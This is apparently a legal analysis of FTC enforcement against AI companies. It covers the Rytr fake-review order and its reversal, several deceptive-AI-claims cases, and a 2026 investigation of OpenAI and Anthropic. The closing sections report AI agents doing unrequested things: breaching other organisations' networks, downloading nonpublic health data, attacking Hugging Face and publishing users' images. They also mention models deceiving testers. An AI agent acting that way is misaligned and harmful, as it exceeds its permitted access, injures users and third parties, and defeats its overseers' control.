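The majority argued that the feature was likely to cause substantial injury because people who trust fake reviews waste money on poor products, and honest businesses lose sales. Consumer Reports said the FTC did not need to show that anyone had posted a review, because the statute covers likely injury. The dissenters called this speculation because the FTC had not identified a single published review, though Holyoak acknowledged in a footnote that some of the high-volume examples seemed likely to have been fake if anyone used them. The majority's inference seems reasonable for the heaviest users, since it is difficult to think of an innocent reason to generate 83,000 reviews of moving services, but it is much weaker for everyone else.

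The majority's position was strongest on whether consumers could avoid the injury. A shopper has no practical way to tell an invented dog owner's review from a real one's, and neither dissenter argued otherwise.

The FTC's case was weakest on the benefits. The agency asserted there were none, while Holyoak listed the time users saved, the honest reviews they might not otherwise have written, and the convenience of a subscription without word limits. Neither gave figures. Holyoak's last point does little to defend unlimited reviews, because Rytr could have capped reviews without limiting emails and blog posts. A cap of 20 reviews a month would have preserved nearly all the honest uses and stopped the subscriber who was generating reviews of replica handbags.

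Consumer Reports came close to this argument when it compared Rytr to Qchex, an online service that let customers create cheques on any bank account without properly checking that they controlled it. The FTC won that case on the ground that failing to take reasonable precautions was unfair. A charge that Rytr had failed to limit or monitor bulk use, similar to the charge against Rite Aid, would have been easier to defend than a claim that the feature had no legitimate use. But Qchex's customers had written fraudulent cheques, so the FTC would still have needed better evidence of harm from Rytr.

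The FTC could probably have obtained some of that evidence. It had samples of Rytr's output and could have searched review sites for the same sentences. It could have sent civil investigative demands to the heaviest subscribers and asked what they did with the text. Complaints to Rytr or messages between its employees might have shown that the company knew about the misuse. A count of everyone who used the feature would have shown what share of them the 630 were. The FTC has not disclosed whether it tried any of this. Ferguson wrote that he was not aware of any Rytr-generated review that had deceived consumers.

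### The final order and its reversal

The FTC made the order final on 16 December 2024, again by a 3-2 vote. The order barred Rytr for 20 years from selling or promoting any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose. Rytr paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the charges. It had already withdrawn the feature before the FTC announced the case, and the order did not restrict its other tools. A customer could presumably still use one of them to write a review, as long as Rytr did not promote the tool for that use.

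In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which followed from an executive order President Trump signed in January. The plan instructed the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December, Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, voted 2-0 to set the Rytr order aside. Rytr consented and waived its right to formal notice and 30 days to respond. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the FTC seldom cancels a consent order unless the company has asked it to.

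In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners largely adopted the 2024 dissents. They listed three situations in which a supplier may be liable: when it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law. They found that the complaint against Rytr fit none of these. On unfairness, they concluded that the FTC had not adequately alleged a likely injury or shown that any harm outweighed the benefits.

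They reasoned that if Rytr had not broken the law, the order protected nobody and therefore placed an undue burden on innovation. They gave no separate evidence of a burden, such as a product that Rytr had abandoned or customers it had lost, and cited no new facts about the feature. The Action Plan gave them a reason to reopen the case, but their legal argument came from the dissents.

That argument is reasonable, particularly on the missing published reviews, but the commissioners were careless in describing the original complaint. They wrote that the FTC had acknowledged a legitimate use, "creating an editable first draft of a review". The paragraph they cited mentions neither drafts nor editing. It describes "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews" that take little effort to produce, which are as useful to people faking reviews as to honest customers. The commissioners also referred to users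 who generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, but the FTC had alleged that 24 subscribers generated more than 10,000 each.

The reversal is narrower than some of the language around it suggests. Ferguson and Meador kept the means and instrumentalities doctrine and based their decision on the specific facts alleged against Rytr. Because they accepted "reason to know", a supplier that ignores clear signs of fraud could still be liable, for example if it kept selling its software after repeated complaints about fake reviews the software produced. They promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive people about what AI can do, citing DoNotPay. No judge reviewed the original order or its cancellation, so a future Commission could return to the broader reading.

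### Criticism and the rule against fake reviews

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) condemned the decision the next day. Ben Winters, the group's director of AI and privacy, called it "a green light for scammers" and said it signaled to Americans that mass-produced fake reviews were acceptable if a tech company used AI to make them. The FTC does not appear to have responded directly. In the FTC's announcement of the reversal, Christopher Mufarrige, head of its consumer protection bureau, had said that the law does not condemn a technology merely because someone could misuse it. His statement does not address the majority's claim that misuse was the feature's main purpose.

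Advertising Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* acknowledged a good-faith case for the reversal but raised concerns about its effect on businesses. Companies study FTC settlements to learn what the agency expects, and those settlements are a less reliable guide if a new majority may cancel them. By its count, the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year.

Fake reviews can still violate Section 5, so Winters's criticism goes too far if it suggests that they are now legal. In August 2024 the FTC also issued a rule specifically against them. According to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*, the rule bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and the FTC can seek civil penalties for knowing violations. The Rytr decision therefore doesn't protect a moving company that posts invented testimonials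 about itself.

Mondaq reported that the FTC also warned companies about possible violations of the rule in the same week as the reversal. Pursuing businesses that publish fake reviews, rather than the makers of writing tools, avoids most of the legal difficulties in Rytr. But it requires much more investigation, because the FTC has to find each business, while a single case against a supplier could affect hundreds of them.

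Advertising Law Updates expected more reversals. Mintz and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* both describe the Rytr reversal as the first action under the Action Plan's review instruction. The FTC does not appear to have changed any other order under that instruction by early December 2026.

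## AI enforcement after the sweep, late 2024 to December 2026

Khan's FTC brought three more cases over AI claims before she left. In November 2024 it accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its scanners find weapons in schools. In December it brought a case against IntelliVision over claims that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. In January 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities. President Trump made Ferguson chairman later that month.

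### A commission of one party

In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC Act lets a president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the administration told Slaughter only that keeping her on was inconsistent with its priorities. A lower court found her firing unlawful under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that protected FTC commissioners from dismissal over policy.

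The Supreme Court sided with Trump on 29 June 2026 (ABC News, *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing*, 2026) by a vote of 6-3 (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an agency that enforces some 80 statutes is executing the law, so its members must answer to the president. The majority overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the decision "grievously wrong".

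The FTC still can't have more than three commissioners from one party, but nothing obliges a president to fill the other two seats. When the FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025, Ferguson and Meador were its only members, and nobody appears to have joined them since. In November 2026 Trump withdrew one nominee, the businessman David MacNeil, and nominated Mufarrige, the head of the consumer protection bureau. Godoy (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, that Mufarrige would be the third Republican and that the administration was hurrying to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

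*FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Wiley, argues that greater presidential control makes enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. That helps companies like Rytr, which got out of a 20-year order after one year, but it could hurt companies that have built their business on the current FTC's restraint.

### Workado, Air AI and Cox Media Group

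Under Ferguson, the FTC kept bringing the kind of case that all five commissioners had supported in 2024.

Workado advertised a tool that it said could detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text, with 98 percent accuracy. According to the FTC, the tool was only 53 percent accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text, which is barely better than chance if half the texts come from AI. Workado had also said that it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

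That probably explains much of the gap, since a detector can do well on the kind of text it was trained on and badly on other text. People other than the customer were also at risk, since a teacher who believed the 98 percent figure could feel almost certain when accusing an honest student of cheating.

Workado is close to a textbook substantiation case. The company paid nothing under the order, which became final in August 2025. The order bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' accuracy without reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and email customers about the settlement.

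The Air AI case involved much larger sums. The company sold business coaching, software that it said could replace human sales and service staff on phone calls, and the right to resell that software. In August 2025 the FTC sued the company and its owners over claims about business growth, earnings and refund guarantees. It alleged that buyers did not get the promised earnings, that Air AI did not honour its guarantees, and that some buyers lost as much as $250,000. Many buyers were small businesses, which the FTC treats as consumers when they make purchases.

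The Air AI case resembles the storefront cases of 2024, including in its use of the Business Opportunity Rule, although Air AI's buyers were paying for an AI product. The outcome was also similar, with the FTC announcing in 2026 that Air AI and its owners would accept a ban on marketing business opportunities.

Cox Media Group and two marketing firms offered small businesses an AI-powered service called "Active Listening", which they said could target advertisements using conversations that smart devices picked up in real time. They also claimed that the people overheard had consented. In complaints issued in May 2026, the FTC alleged that the service actually relied on email lists resold by data brokers, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)*. Some of the data came from people who had not consented to its collection.

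The customers received mailing lists instead of the eavesdropping service they had paid for. If the service had worked as advertised, the FTC might have had a far more serious privacy case. The three firms agreed to pay about $930,000 in total, nearly five times what DoNotPay paid. The FTC announced the final orders on 27 August 2026.

The FTC did not use the name Operation AI Comply in its headlines on any of these three cases, and it does not seem to have announced another sweep under that name. But it has continued to follow up on older cases. In January 2026, for example, it opened a claims process for users of the anonymous messaging app NGL who might be owed refunds.

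### The inquiry into companion chatbots

False-advertising law is poorly suited to some of the harms that worry parents and legislators most. A chatbot that acts like a friend may encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it, even if the company never made a false claim about the product. In September 2025, after several families had sued AI companies over teenagers' suicides, the FTC used its 6(b) power to question seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

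The orders cover advertising, safety and the handling of data. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they design and approve chatbot characters, and what they do with the personal information people reveal in conversation. It also asked how they test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. Several of these questions concern issues the FTC raised in its complaint against Rite Aid, which it accused of failing to test and monitor its system. The companies' answers would not by themselves establish that anyone broke the law.

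The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. A similar study of social media and video streaming companies took almost four years, from the agency's orders in December 2020 to the staff report in September 2024.

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). They allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. To prove deception, the states have to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, which should be easier than showing that a chatbot caused a particular child's illness or death.

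### A policy statement aimed at state laws

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage states from regulating AI separately. It directed the FTC, under Ferguson, to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. The order criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results.

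The FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, two days after the Supreme Court's ruling. Branch (2026) notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the statement closely follows two earlier White House documents, the AI Action Plan and an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect an AI system to give the most accurate and faithful response it can, so a developer that quietly steers outputs towards some other goal misleads them. In the agency's view, the developer's motive makes no difference, so the conduct is deceptive even if a state law required it. The FTC asserts that Section 5 of the FTC Act could therefore preempt, or override, some conflicting state AI laws, but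 acknowledges that the Act does not expressly say so.

Suppose an employer asks an AI tool to rank 100 applicants by how likely they are to stay in the job. To comply with a state discrimination law, the developer adjusts the rankings, without telling the employer, so that fewer members of one group end up at the bottom. Under the FTC's reasoning, the developer may have broken Section 5 because the employer expected the tool's best prediction and received something else.

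Part of this is established law. The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive, and a concealed change to a product can mislead the people who buy it. The administration also has a practical argument, since a developer that sells one model nationwide may struggle to satisfy many different state laws. But the law firm Sheppard Mullin, cited by PYMNTS, says the proposal itself puts developers in an increasingly difficult position as more states pass such laws.

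The step from deception to preemption is much weaker. PYMNTS describes the violation as changing outputs without clearly informing users, which suggests that disclosure would avoid it. The developer in the example could comply with state law and tell the employer that it adjusts the rankings for that reason. A conflict with federal law would require something more, such as a state law that forbade the disclosure.

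The claim about users' expectations also needs evidence. Developers routinely train their models to refuse dangerous requests, soften their tone and avoid insulting people, and many users know this. If a company contested the charge, the FTC would probably need surveys or similar evidence to show that users still expect every answer to be as accurate as possible.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined a call for the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and that the agency should focus on its core work of protecting consumers. Their objection is strongest where people disagree about what is true. The FTC can easily establish that a chatbot gave the wrong boiling point for water, but would find it much harder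 to establish which ranking of job applicants or summary of a political dispute is accurate. If it punished developers for choosing the wrong summary, it would be interfering with speech.

The best reply is probably that the FTC would penalise the concealment and leave developers free to choose their outputs. This distinction is fair but does not fully answer the objection, because the FTC must still decide which outputs count as altered and which as accurate. Ferguson's position is also awkward, because he warned in his Rytr dissent that restricting a writing tool could endanger free speech, and the proposal could affect far more software than the Rytr order did.

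The FTC asked for public comments on the proposal and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even a final statement would not bind the courts. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. For now, a developer facing a definite penalty under state law and a speculative charge from the FTC would probably do best to obey the state and disclose what it has changed.

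### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

While the policy statement was open for comment, the FTC was also investigating the largest AI developers. The investigation began over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and an official confirmed it on 30 September 2026. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) notes that the confirmation came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House.

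The background was a series of incidents in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, did things nobody had asked them to do. Agents tied to OpenAI and Anthropic breached the networks of several organisations, according to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's agents also downloaded nonpublic data from Australia's healthcare statistics agency. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on other companies' websites at least 53 times. The agents had taken the images from a training dataset that included material people had submitted to ChatGPT.

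On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to both companies. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages, compared with 20 for the one OpenAI received in 2023. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The stated subject is possible violations of consumer protection law, so the legal basis is the familiar ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

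The FTC also intends to question other organisations. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had helped OpenAI investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had hired METR to review incidents involving Anthropic's agents. Section 5 generally does not apply to genuine nonprofits, so the FTC is more likely to want METR's evidence about its clients than to be preparing a case against METR.

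The FTC sent Anthropic executives demands for testimony on 26 October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A spokesperson told her that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them. The demands appear to be the latest public step in the investigation. The FTC had announced no complaint against either company by early December.

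OpenAI said that safety remained a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Anthropic appears to have made no public statement when the first demands became known. The testimony demands arrived on the day Anthropic pitched its stock market listing to investors. In its filing for the listing, the company said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thinks the focus on Anthropic appears to support that warning, although the FTC has also sent document demands to OpenAI.

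Such suspicions are harder to dispel because Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group Trump set up on AI. The group has told companies to report incidents immediately and fix the cause. Ferguson has also said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. That is reasonable, but in the DoNotPay case he wrote that Congress had not authorised the FTC to regulate AI as such, and Congress has not since given the agency the power to approve models before release.

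### Which safety incidents the law can reach

The FTC's strongest case would probably concern the users' images. If OpenAI promised to protect what people uploaded, and its agents could take pictures from a dataset and publish them, the FTC could compare the promise with the safeguards. It has handled ordinary data breaches this way for many years, and this approach would explain the request for privacy policies.

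The FTC could also allege unfairness. OpenAI might reply that users could have avoided the injury by using the ChatGPT setting that keeps their material out of training. But someone who never opted out could hardly have foreseen that an agent would post their photographs on a stranger's website. The size of the injury is less certain. Fifty-three postings are few for a service with so many users, and the harm would depend on what the pictures showed and who saw them.

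The FTC could also base a case on marketing claims. A company that advertised its agents as safe for handling email or payments needed evidence before making the claim, just as Workado needed evidence for its claim of 98 percent accuracy. Internal reports of agents ignoring instructions could be very damaging to the company in such a case, even if no customer had yet lost anything.

Section 5 is harder to apply to an attack on another company's network. Hugging Face did not rely on an advertisement for the agent that attacked it, so a deception charge would make little sense. To charge unfairness, the FTC would have to identify a substantial injury to consumers, perhaps to people whose data the agent exposed. The presence of some victims in Australia would not necessarily defeat the case, since the FTC Act covers foreign injuries when important parts of the conduct took place in the United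 States.

Some of the behaviour that most worries safety researchers may be beyond the FTC's reach. If an unreleased model deceives its testers in a laboratory, no consumer has bought anything or been harmed. The unfairness test also covers practices that are likely to cause injury, and the FTC could argue that this includes releasing the model or failing to contain it. In Rite Aid, the agency had thousands of false alerts to support a similar argument about inadequate testing. But in Rytr, Ferguson and Meador rejected a prediction of harm because the FTC had not adequately supported it. They would have to explain why a prediction about an unreleased model was better founded. To do that, they would need much of what they have now demanded: the incident records, the test results and testimony from the people who decided what to do about them.
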